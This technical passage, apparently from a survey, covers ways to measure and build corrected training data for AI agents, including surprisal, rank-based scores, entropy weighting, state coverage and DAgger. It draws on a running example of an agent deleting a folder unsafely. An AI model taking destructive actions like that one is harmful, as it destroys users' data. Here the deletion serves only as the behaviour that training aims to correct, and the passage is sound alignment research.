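The excess equals the divergence only if the corrector and the agent are equally unpredictable. Suppose the agent opens its report with "Done" 70% of the time and "Finished" 30% of the time, while the corrector always writes "Done". The corrector's choice has a surprisal of 0.36 nats under the agent, and the agent's own choices average 0.61. The excess is therefore −0.25 nats, although the divergence is 0.36. By this measure, a corrector that works from a fixed template can appear closer to the agent than the agent's own text does, and the excess will overstate the divergence for a team of human editors with varied styles.

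If the corrector is an open model, the developer can estimate the divergence by scoring the corrections under both models and averaging log μ − log π. The developer can't do this if the corrector is a person or a model whose probabilities aren't available. In a full rewrite, the corrector's text and the agent's text follow different histories, so the excess also includes a difference in states.

The divergence itself contains a part that the developer wants. If the corrector always acts safely, then in any one state

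KL(μ ‖ π) = − log π(D | s) + KL(μ ‖ π_D)

where D is now the set of safe actions and π_D is the agent's own distribution, restricted to those actions and rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is the cost of making the agent choose safely, and no correction can avoid it. The second term is zero if the corrections look like the agent's own safe behavior. *ThinkSafe* analyzes a quantity of this second kind and uses perplexity as a rough check on it. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the self-written safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, against 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset from a teacher model. In nats per token, that is 0.44 against 1.99. Both figures still include the entropy of whoever wrote the text, so some of the gap may exist because the teacher's answers were more varied.

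### Rank and surprisal together

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the closest data, meaning the data with the lowest surprisal, trains the best models. They had eleven teacher models each write long solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five pretrained student models on each teacher's solutions and measured the students' accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The results below are for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B, and six of the teachers.

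| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Mean surprisal | Rank-Surprisal Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 52.0% | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 50.0% | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3% | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8% | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6% | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7% | 1.36 | 3.83 |

Moderate surprisal did best. The most familiar solutions, from Magistral-Small, trained a mediocre student, and the least familiar trained the worst. Yang, Lai and colleagues suggest that familiar text has little to teach, while very foreign text is hard to absorb. They argue that good data should be improbable in absolute terms and yet rank high among the alternatives. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio puts this into one number, and lower is better:

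RSR = Σₖ min(rankₖ, 100) / Σₖ surprisalₖ

Three tokens show how the ratio behaves:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank / surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the folder check | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Odd word in the corrector's prose | 0.002 | 6.2 | 60 | 9.7 |
| Closing bracket of a tool call | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |

The folder check scores well because it is the agent's second choice. The bracket shows why the formula divides one sum by another. If it averaged the ratios of single tokens instead, a few near-certain tokens would dominate the average. Dividing the sums is equivalent to averaging the token ratios weighted by surprisal, so near-certain tokens have little effect on the result.

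Yang, Lai and colleagues simulated a student with a dominant way of writing and a minor one that it knows but seldom uses. Tokens from the minor pattern and tokens from an unrelated source had similar average probabilities (0.10 and 0.08) but very different average ranks (4.3 and 11.6). A safe action that the agent already takes in one run out of fifty resembles the minor pattern.

Across the eleven teachers, the average Spearman correlation between the ratio and the student's later accuracy was 0.86 in absolute value. (Spearman's coefficient compares rank orders, and 1 is perfect agreement.) Mean rank reached 0.59 and mean surprisal 0.49. A simple quality score based on word frequencies, which ignores the student, reached 0.65. Fujikawa and colleagues also got a weak result for mean likelihood in their work on agents.

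Each correlation rests on only eleven datasets, so a coefficient has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio's correlation exceeds that for all five students, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, while mean surprisal's does so for only one. However, the students all trained on the same eleven datasets, so they are not five independent tests. The result is also sensitive to the cap on rank. The average correlation is 0.86 with a cap of 100, 0.82 with 500, and 0.70 with 50, the same as with no cap. Of the caps reported, 100 did best, but on the same data that produced the headline figure. On the other hand, 200 trajectories per teacher gave as high a correlation as the full 5,000, so the measure takes little compute to try.

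A selection experiment gives stronger evidence, because it uses the measures to choose the training data. For each problem, Yang, Lai and colleagues picked one of 33 candidate solutions by a fixed rule, then trained the five students on the chosen solutions. The accuracies below are averages over the five students.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.0% |
| Lowest mean surprisal | 45.1% |
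| Highest quality according to a language model | 48.5% |
| Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 51.3% |

Choosing the most familiar solution was barely better than choosing at random. This fits the earlier finding that training an agent on its own edits worked less well than training it on a stronger model's edits.

Yang, Lai and colleagues worked only with mathematical reasoning, and it is uncertain how far the ratio carries over to corrected agent runs. The ratio rewards surprisal wherever it occurs, so it can favor needless rewriting. In the disk example, suppose the mean rank is 6 in step 6 of the single-step edit and 1.4 in the other steps, which are the agent's own text. In the full rewrite, suppose it is 5 in step 6 and 2.6 in the other steps. The ratio is then 3.05 for the single-step edit and 2.81 for the full rewrite, so a developer choosing the lower ratio would pick the full rewrite,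 in which five steps were rewritten needlessly. Over step 6 alone, the ratios are nearly equal, at 2.4 for the single-step edit and 2.5 for the full rewrite.

### A larger study that favors low perplexity

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten English datasets and usually 1,000 examples from each. On 12 benchmarks, data with lower perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains in many, though not all, of the tasks and models. Perplexity predicted the gains better than the length of the examples did, and better than the similarity in content between training data and benchmark, which had a correlation of only 0.11 with the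 gains.

Harada and colleagues compared general chat, code, mathematics and classic language-processing tasks, so their datasets differ in subject, format and authorship. The FLAN dataset, for example, consists largely of very short examples, and training on it lowered scores on most benchmarks. Short answers tend to have high surprisal per token because they contain little predictable text to bring the average down. If that holds for FLAN, some of the correlation may come from the terse format rather than from unfamiliarity. Yang, Lai and colleagues compared long solutions to the same problems, so subject and format vary much less in their data.

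The two studies probably also covered different ranges of surprisal. In the table for Qwen-2.5-7B, mean surprisal runs from 0.55 to 1.36 nats, and five of the six datasets lie below 0.85. The other study's ten datasets are likely to spread further because they are of different kinds. If the true relationship is a hump that peaks at moderate surprisal, data from a wide range would mostly show the downward slope, while data from a narrow range near the peak would show hardly any trend. The poor result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose solutions had by far the highest surprisal, is consistent with both studies.

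The two studies also measured different outcomes. Harada and colleagues measured the average change on broad benchmarks after brief training, which favors data that leaves existing abilities intact. Yang, Lai and colleagues measured skill at hard mathematics after training on thousands of long solutions, which favors data with something to teach. A developer of corrected data cares about both, because the agent has to learn a safe action that is new to it and still be able to do its job. It is reasonable to expect low perplexity to predict whether the agent keeps its abilities better than it predicts whether the agent learns the safe action.

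The results of a smaller study agree with those of Harada and colleagues. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained small models on summaries of court opinions. Summaries by Qwen3-14B worked better as training data than those by GPT-5-mini or legal experts, and the paper attributes this to their lower perplexity under the students. Perplexity on the Qwen3-14B summaries fell from 19.3 for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 9.7 for one with 8 billion. Training on the experts' summaries harmed the largest student most, and that student also had the widest gap in perplexity between the two sources. But the study compared only three sources of summaries, so perplexity is one of several possible explanations.

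### Where the agent is confident and the correction disagrees

A token can be improbable because the agent is unsure and many continuations are plausible, or because the agent is nearly certain of something else. Surprisal can be the same in both cases, but entropy is high in the first and low in the second. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, measured both quantities in fine-tuning data and in models' own rollouts. Most tokens in the rollouts had either high probability or high entropy. The fine-tuning data also contained a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, which they call "confident conflicts".

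They suspected that these tokens make the model forget abilities it had before training. To test this, they removed from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. The drop in general ability nearly disappeared.

Diao and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the gradient, but this explanation is only partly convincing at the output layer. The gradient there is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other token. If the recorded token has probability 0.02, the gradient has length 1.39 when one other token has the remaining 0.98, and about 1 when hundreds of tokens share it. The two gradients differ more in direction, because the update lowers the probability of one very likely token in the first case and spreads the decrease over hundreds of tokens in the second.

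Masking tokens outright can make a model worse. In a later experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. After training, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 68.3% to 65.6%. They therefore prefer a soft version, which multiplies each token's loss by its entropy. They compute the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens and divide it by its maximum, log 20 (about 3.0).

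| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Loss weighted by probability alone | 63.5% | 78.1% |
| Loss weighted by entropy | 69.3% | 80.1% |

Weighting by entropy kept the gain in mathematics and avoided most of the forgetting. The result was less favorable on tool use, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 60.5% to 61.4% and entropy weighting raised it only to 60.8%, a third of the gain. General ability fell to 74.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 77.5% with entropy weighting.

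The method has a serious drawback for safety edits, because the correction is often a confident conflict, meaning a token the agent finds unlikely while being confident in a different one. If a single token at step 6 determines whether the agent deletes the folder or checks it, and the entropy there is 0.1 nats, that token gets a weight of 0.03 and its contribution to the loss falls from 3.9 nats to 0.13. A connecting word in the corrector's reasoning, where the entropy is 2.1 nats, keeps 70% of its weight. The agent would then learn almost entirely the corrector's phrasing.

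Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for overriding a belief, such as an outdated fact, and that it preserves a model's confident errors. The same limitation applies to an unsafe habit that the agent follows 98% of the time. The problem is milder for an agent whose behavior varies. If it already checked the folder in 40% of runs, the weight would be 0.22.

Confident conflicts are still useful as a diagnostic if the developer counts those inside the edited steps separately from those outside. A conflict inside an edited step may be what the edit is meant to teach, but conflicts elsewhere are probably avoidable damage, and many will be formatting errors. An agent is usually very confident about every bracket in its own tool-call syntax, so a corrector that uses a different syntax creates a conflict at every call.

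It is also unclear how much forgetting these tokens cause in general. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and entropy-weighted fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate separately for each because reweighting the loss changes which rate works best. Training a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 lowered its general reasoning score from 61.8% to 59.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 60.2% with entropy weighting. For a model of the same size that already imitated DeepSeek-R1, entropy weighting did 1.3 points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

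How far a model moves during training does not reliably predict forgetting either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the KL divergence per token between fine-tuned models and their originals on the training data. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on the other, and each correlation used only six models.

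### Surprisal relative to the agent's own uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that combines surprisal and entropy, as part of what they call Distribution Discriminant Theory. For each token,

φₖ = log π(xₖ | cₖ) + Hₖ

φ is the entropy at a position minus the surprisal of the token there. If the agent wrote the token itself, φ averages zero, because entropy is the average surprisal of the agent's own choices. A strongly negative φ means the token is much less probable than the agent's own would be at that position. The folder check has φ = 0.1 − 3.9 = −3.8. A word with a surprisal of 2.5 nats where the entropy is 2.1 has φ = −0.4. Because the entropy serves as a baseline at each position, φ doesn't need the separate rollouts that mean surprisal needs for its baseline.

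On text from another source μ, φ averages −KL(μ ‖ π) − H(μ) + H(π), where π is the model. This is the excess surprisal described earlier with its sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues give the average as −KL(μ ‖ π), which is exact only when μ and π have the same entropy. In the example of the corrector that always writes "Done", φ is +0.25 even though the divergence is positive. A φ near zero therefore doesn't prove that the corrections match the agent's distribution.

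Zhang and colleagues plotted φ for several models and datasets. Most tokens had similar values whoever wrote them, because grammar determines most of a text. A small number of outliers distinguished outside text from the model's own. Differences in style appeared mainly in conjunctions and transitional words. The team also found that solutions a model writes after seeing the reference answer can score as foreign even when they look like its usual style to a human reader.

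The theory includes a bound on false alarms. Clip each φ to the range from −B to B, and let S be the sum over a trajectory and V the sum of the variances at each position. For the agent's own text,

P(S ≤ −d) ≤ exp( −d² / (2(V + Bd/3)) )

This example uses B = 5 and 400 tokens with a variance of 0.5 each, so V = 200. The single-step edit falls short by about 84 nats in total, and the agent's own text would fall that short with a probability of at most 0.00003. If a corrector changes only the decision and words it exactly as the agent would, the shortfall is 3.8 nats and the bound is 0.97, which is no evidence of an edit. A test on whole trajectories therefore detects foreign style much more easily than a changed decision.

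Zhang and colleagues also trained models only on tokens with φ above a threshold. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Tokens kept | Qwen Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| φ above −1 | 52.7% | 55.7% |
| φ above −5 | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| φ above −10 | 52.8% | 52.5% |

The middle setting again did best, this time for single tokens instead of whole datasets. The strictest threshold would delete the folder check from training, and the middle one would keep it. But where the agent is nearly certain, a threshold of −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.007. A safe action that the agent takes less than once in 150 attempts would fall below it, and the cases where safe actions are that rare most need correcting. The loss function that Zhang and colleagues build on φ has the same weakness, because it multiplies each token's loss by π(xₖ | cₖ) raised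 to the power exp(−φₖ). For the folder check, this factor is 0.02 to the power 45, which is effectively zero.

Neither entropy nor φ takes account of what a token is for. Ishmam and Marino use a more direct test for the reasoning that precedes an action. They delete one sentence or clause from the correction and measure how much the log-probability of the corrected action falls:

Δ = log π(a* | h, full reasoning) − log π(a* | h, reasoning without the sentence)

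In the disk run, deleting "a nightly job may still be writing here" should make the check much less likely, while deleting "let me proceed carefully" probably should not. Measuring this effect takes one more forward pass per sentence. When Ishmam and Marino weighted the loss by this effect, their 4-billion-parameter web agent succeeded on 38.5% of tasks, compared with 36.3% with equal weights and 33.0% with weights based on perplexity. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the ranking is only suggestive.

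### Unfamiliar corrections may not last

So far, forgetting has meant that the agent loses other abilities while it learns the correction. The agent can also forget the correction itself during further training by the developer or a customer. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that likelihood helps predict which examples a model will forget in this way.

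They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, a public 7-billion-parameter model, on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, and measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction data before and after. The loss rose most on the examples to which the base model, the version before any instruction tuning, had assigned the lowest probability. Even among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had the same loss, there was about a quarter as much forgetting on those the base model had found more probable as on those it had found less probable, so how well the instruction-tuned model had learned the examples does not fully explain the pattern. The pattern also held within individual sources of the instruction data.

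Experiments with smaller models suggest that familiarity with training data reduces later forgetting and doesn't just correlate with it. Feng and colleagues mixed some of the later training data into the pretraining of models with 135 million parameters. After the main round of training on that data, models with and without this early exposure performed almost equally well. After further training on a different subject, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of what they had learned. At 1 billion parameters, the benefit appeared in most settings but not all.

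One explanation comes from a simplified linear network. In this network, a feature that is absent when a training stage begins stays absent, so the network can learn a new task only by changing features it also uses for other things, and later training reverses those changes. Early exposure to the task gives it separate features, which later training on other subjects does not change.

This is a reason to score the edits in corrected data under the base model as well as the current agent. Two corrections that are equally likely under the agent can still differ in how well their effects survive later training. The evidence concerns the loss on written examples, though, and an agent's choices may not fade at the same rate as its predictions of text. A developer who has to use unfamiliar corrections can at least repeat the free-running safety tests after every later round of training.

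## Whether the data covers the states the agent reaches

A likelihood score depends only on the histories in the corrected data, so it gives no information about histories that are missing. Suppose that in the disk-space task the agent finds the old export folder in 60% of its runs, a large database directory in 30%, and only package caches in 10%. If every corrected record deals with the export folder, the agent may assign high likelihood to all of the text except the safety decision. But the records contain no example of what to do about the database, which the agent would delete just as readily.

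A gap can also build up over many steps. Suppose the agent takes the corrector's action with probability 0.9 at every step. Each recorded action then has a surprisal of only 0.1 nats, but the agent matches all of the first 20 actions in just 12% of runs. In the rest, it reaches states that the record doesn't contain.

### Coverage as a ratio of visit frequencies

Let d(s) be the frequency with which the agent visits state s when it acts alone, and let ν(s) be that state's share of the corrected data. Reinforcement-learning theory calls the largest ratio between them the concentrability coefficient:

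C = max over s of d(s) / ν(s)

The coefficient limits how much worse the agent can do in use than on the data. If its average error rate is e in the states of the corrected data, its error rate in the states it visits is at most C · e. For example, suppose the developer adds a few records about the other directories:

| What the agent has found | Share of the agent's runs | Share of the corrected data | Ratio |
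|---|---|---|---|
| Export folder | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Database directory | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Package caches only | 10% | 5% | 2 |

Here C is 6. If the trained agent acts unsafely in 1% of the data's states, it could act unsafely in up to 6% of its own runs. The rate reaches 6% if all its errors concern the database, because a 20% error rate there adds 1 percentage point to the average on the data and 6 points in use. If the data had no database records, C would be infinite, and a perfect score on the data would not guarantee safe behavior in use.

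The ratio runs in one direction. States that appear in the data but never in the agent's runs do no harm, except that they take up space. (The coverage profile in the next section is a different quantity, which concerns likelihood ratios.)

Nobody can compute C for text histories by counting. If the agent writes 40 tokens per step at 0.4 nats each, a typical first step has a probability of about one in nine million. Two rollouts will almost never share a history after that, so nearly every observed ratio is zero or infinite.

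The ratio at a single recorded history can be computed from both models' probabilities, because the environment's terms cancel. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compute it for a student model and the stronger teacher that trains it. Along the teacher's own trajectories, the ratio of student to teacher probability falls steadily with each turn. The ratio can be used to identify recorded histories the student would seldom reach, but not histories the student would reach that are missing from the record.

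### Substitutes that treat similar histories as one

The practical alternative is to compare histories by similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector φ(s), and texts with similar content usually get nearby vectors. The developer embeds the history before each step in both the corrected data and the agent's rollouts, then compares the two sets of vectors.

**Nearest-neighbor coverage** is the closest match to the definition of state coverage. For each of the n states that the agent visits at step t, find the nearest state in the corrected data D at that step and check whether it lies within a radius r:

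coverage = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ min over s′ in D of ‖φ(sᵢ) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ r ]

The split-half baseline from the agent's own rollouts can set the radius. The radius r is the 95th percentile of the distances from each state in one half to its nearest neighbor in the other, so the agent's own behavior has 95% coverage by construction. Rollouts diverge as they go on, so the radius usually grows with t. A large radius at late steps can make coverage look better than it is, so the results should include the radius.

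**Fréchet distance** fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and compares their means m and covariance matrices Σ:

FD² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) needs no Gaussian. It uses a similarity score such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) and compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

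Leaving out the comparison of each state with itself makes the estimate unbiased, even for small samples.

**A classifier** can also learn to distinguish the agent's states from those in the data. With equal numbers of both, an accuracy of 50% on held-out rollouts means it found no difference. If c(s) is its estimated probability that s came from the agent, c / (1 − c) estimates the ratio d / ν, so the states with the highest c are candidates for gaps in the data. But a classifier will use any cue, so if the corrector always begins with "Let me first verify", accuracy may approach 100% even though the situations are the same.

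The last three measures count differences in both directions, so they also penalize data that covers harmless states the agent never visits. All four depend on the embedding, which may be affected more by a 900-token file listing than by the short command that deleted a folder. A simple test is to embed pairs of histories that differ only in a dangerous action. If the distance between two such histories is below r, the radius is too wide or the embedding is too coarse.

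Embedding each history twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, also helps. *State-OPD* (2026), a study of how to train agents on a teacher's advice, defines the "interaction state" as the task, the executed actions and the observations, which corresponds to the version without reasoning. The paper proves that the interaction state holds as much information about the environment as the full history, as long as the agent affects the environment only through its actions and all feedback appears in the observations. If coverage is high for interaction states and low for full histories, the gap is mainly in the reasoning text.

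### The disk run, step by step

Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent always finds the export folder, and that training raises how often it checks the folder from 2% to 90% of runs. The figures below are invented but show a plausible pattern.

| State | Single-step edit | Regenerated ending | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Before step 4 | 92% | 92% | 66% |
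| Before step 6 | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Before step 7, trained agent | 9% | 83% | 55% |
| Before step 7, original agent | 88% | 2% | 1% |

Coverage is complete before step 1, because the history contains only the task. In the full rewrite, coverage then falls as the history fills with the corrector's wording. At step 7, the ranking depends on which agent supplies the rollouts, because the original agent has usually deleted the folder by then, while the trained agent has usually checked it.

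Before training, we can approximate the trained agent by instructing the original agent to check before deleting anything, although the instruction may also change other behavior.

An average over steps would hide most of this. For the trained agent, average coverage over all ten steps could be about 60% for both the single-step edit and the full rewrite, even though coverage drops abruptly after the check for the first and is mediocre throughout for the second. An average over tasks could similarly hide poor coverage of states where a destructive action is available, because they may be a small minority, so coverage in those states should be reported separately.

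### How far software agents drift from their expert

Lauffer and colleagues measured the distance between the states that student and expert agents reach when fixing software bugs. The students were models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both already fine-tuned on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 problems at random, generated 50 rollouts per model at a temperature of 0.1, and embedded the full history at each turn as a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each turn, they drew groups of 10 rollouts, fitted a Gaussian to each group, and averaged the Fréchet distance over all student-expert pairs of groups.

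The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The KL divergence between the Gaussians followed a similar trend. Imitating the expert's complete runs evidently did not keep the students in the expert's states.

The size of the distance is less trustworthy than its direction, because ten points can't determine a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but the matrix estimated from ten points has variance in at most nine directions, which inflates the distance. If two groups of ten come from the same distribution, with equal variance in every direction, their true distance is zero, but the estimated FD² is about 2.1 times the total variance. The sample means contribute 0.2 times the total variance, and the covariance matrices contribute 1.9 times because the two sets of nine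 directions hardly overlap. The bias is smaller for real embeddings, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions.

Lauffer and colleagues compared random subsets of the expert's own trajectories and found that the distance stayed very low, so sampling error alone is unlikely to have produced the rise. But the bias depends on how widely the rollouts spread, and the students' runs may spread more than the expert's, especially late in a task. Comparing random subsets of each student's rollouts in the same way would show how much of the rise comes from this bias. A developer repeating the measurement could also reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions first, or use the unbiased MMD.

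### Training on corrections from the agent's own states

The measured drift is the reason for the mid-run handovers described earlier, which Lauffer and colleagues call on-policy expert corrections. They kept only runs that passed the unit tests and had no repetitive loops. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
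|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |
| Corrections, with the student's turns also in the loss | 31.8% |

The model trained on the equal mixture resolved 23 more issues than the one trained on 2,000 full expert runs, and it beat the one trained on 3,000 expert runs with about a third less data. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Mixtures also did better than corrections or full expert runs alone. Corrections start from the student's states, and full expert runs show good behavior from the beginning of a task.

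If corrections help by covering the states the student reaches, later corrections should help more, because the student has drifted further by then. Lauffer and colleagues grouped their corrections by the turn at which the expert took over, and trained a student on each group separately, using 372 corrections plus 372 full expert runs. The student resolved 31% of issues with takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% at turns 16 to 30. The order fits the prediction, but the highest and lowest results differ by eight issues out of 500, which is well within chance. None of the three sets improved much on the untrained student's 31.2%.

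The last row of the table is better evidence that closeness to the agent is not enough. The student's own turns lie in exactly the states it visits and are as likely under its own distribution as any text can be, but including them in the loss removed nearly all of the benefit of the expert's turns. The same model also got much worse after training only on its own successful runs. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a summary of the same research, attributes the damage to training that reinforces the model's bad habits. In the 7-billion-parameter model, including the student's turns made no difference.

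Repetition is one such habit. Some tasks are so easy that an agent can read the same files dozens of times and still pass the tests, so a filter based on success keeps the run. Removing these runs, which made up less than 4% of the data for the larger model, improved results by 3.6 points. In corrected safety data, a run can likewise end safely and still contain careless steps. To maintain coverage, the developer can keep the agent's earlier steps as context and mask them in the loss.

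### Equal drift and unequal forgetting

The two models in Nie's comparison, which had drifted equally far by MMD, both started from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One went through deliberately harsh fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other was a student that learned from this damaged model, which wrote short continuations of the student's own partial answers.

| Training | MMD from the original model | GSM8K | Share of other abilities kept |
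|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.8% | – |
| Harsh fine-tuning | 0.01093 | 42.0% | 83% |
| Continuations by the damaged model | 0.01092 | 46.6% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 47.2% | 99% |
| Continuations by a mildly fine-tuned model | 0.01470 | 51.2% | 98% |

The model that drifted furthest kept 98% of its other abilities, so among these models a larger distance did not mean more forgetting. The student of the damaged model also outperformed its teacher on every test. Nie's explanation is that a teacher can visit bad states and still give useful guidance in the student's states.

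Nie compared each model's rollouts before and after training, so these distances do not measure coverage, which compares the training data with the rollouts. A large change in the states a model visits may even be the purpose of the training, as when an agent starts to check folders. The experiment shows that drift predicts forgetting poorly in one small model, but it does not show whether coverage predicts transfer. Measuring the MMD between two batches of the original model's rollouts would also help show whether 0.0109 is close to sampling noise.

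### DAgger

The standard way to obtain coverage is to collect the data in the agent's own states. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this in rounds. In round i:

1. A mixture of the expert and the current agent acts in the environment. The expert takes each turn with probability βᵢ, and the agent takes it otherwise.
2. At every state s that the mixture visits, the expert supplies the action a* that it would take there, whoever acts.
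3. The pairs (s, a*) join the data from all earlier rounds.
4. The agent trains on the combined data, and βᵢ falls toward zero for the next round.

Combining the data from all rounds bounds the concentrability coefficient C. After N rounds of equal size, each round makes up 1/N of the data, so no state can be more than N times as frequent in one round as in the whole. If the agent acted alone in one of the rounds, C is at most N for that version of the agent. The newest version may visit states that the data doesn't cover, which is why the method repeats. Under suitable assumptions, repeating it keeps the total error proportional to the length of the task, while the error of plain imitation grows quadratically in the worst case.

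Li, Qiang and colleagues applied DAgger to two Qwen3 models on 2,338 software tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert. They compared it with three other ways of using the same expert. The first was fine-tuning on the expert's successful runs. The second was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and is then trained to match the expert's probabilities at each token the student wrote. In the third, the student began each run and the expert finished it, much as in on-policy expert corrections. They evaluated the models on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

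| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Expert's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The order is the same at both sizes, which makes up for standard errors of about 2 points. The models trained on the expert's own runs, which cover the student's states worst, came last among the trained models. But on-policy distillation, which uses only the student's states, did worse than either mixture. Li, Qiang and colleagues explain that a weak student's early runs often fail before they reach anything productive, so the teacher ends up giving advice on runs that are already beyond recovery. Distillation also uses a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the states.

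Applying DAgger to corrected safety data would mean running the agent in a sandbox and asking the corrector at every step what to do, whether or not the agent is about to do harm. Runs that lead to the database directory would then appear in the data as often as the agent produces them.

### A few steps from the corrector

DAgger collects one expert action per state, while on-policy expert corrections let the expert finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests continuations of intermediate length. The student trains on full demonstrations, then attempts the training tasks. At a random turn, the teacher takes over for at most K turns, and the original model is then trained on the demonstrations and these continuations. The table shows, for each environment, the shortest continuation that clearly improved on the initial student and at least matched the best model trained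 on demonstrations alone.

| Environment | Teacher turns | Difference from demonstrations alone, in points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions answered by search | 2 | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, command-line tasks | 3 | +5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator | Until the end | +1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

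On the command-line tasks, the most similar to the disk run, three teacher turns beat one by 7.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 15.0. Letting the teacher continue to the end brought no detectable further gain. Nie found a similar but larger difference. Matching the teacher on single tokens dropped the student's GSM8K score to 4%, while short continuations worked.

A likely reason is that one action shows how to begin a recovery but not how to continue it. In the disk run, two more steps after the folder check would show the agent finding the nightly job and leaving the folder alone. Ten more steps would mostly cover states that resulted from the corrector's choices.

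Training on late teacher steps may even lower accuracy. In one variant, the teacher continued only failed runs, and the training set included only the continuations that succeeded. On HotpotQA, dropping everything after the third teacher turn removed just 1.6% of the training text and raised accuracy by 0.3 points (0.02 to 0.66). The paper's tentative explanation is that long continuations often come from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded.

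Filtering by outcome had no clear effect on accuracy by itself. Continuing only the failed runs cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. The equivalent for safety is to correct only the runs in which the agent did something unsafe. This saves money, but it leaves out the safe runs, from which the agent would learn when no correction is necessary.

### When the corrector is in unfamiliar states

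Collecting data in the agent's states has a drawback, which is that the corrector may be unreliable there. A strong model rarely gets itself into the tangles that a weak one does, so it may have little idea of how to get out. Liao and colleagues express this as a bound with two terms. Let dₜ be the distribution of the student's histories at turn t, and ρₜ the distribution of the histories in training. Then

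| ideal loss − training loss | ≤ Σₜ [ 2B · TV(dₜ, ρₜ) + E over h from ρₜ of ε(h) ]

The ideal loss compares the student with the best possible advice on the student's own histories, and B is an upper limit on that loss at any history. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The error ε(h) is the change in the loss at history h when the teacher's advice replaces the best possible advice. Training on the student's histories makes the TV term zero but may enlarge the error term. Training on the teacher's histories has the opposite effect.

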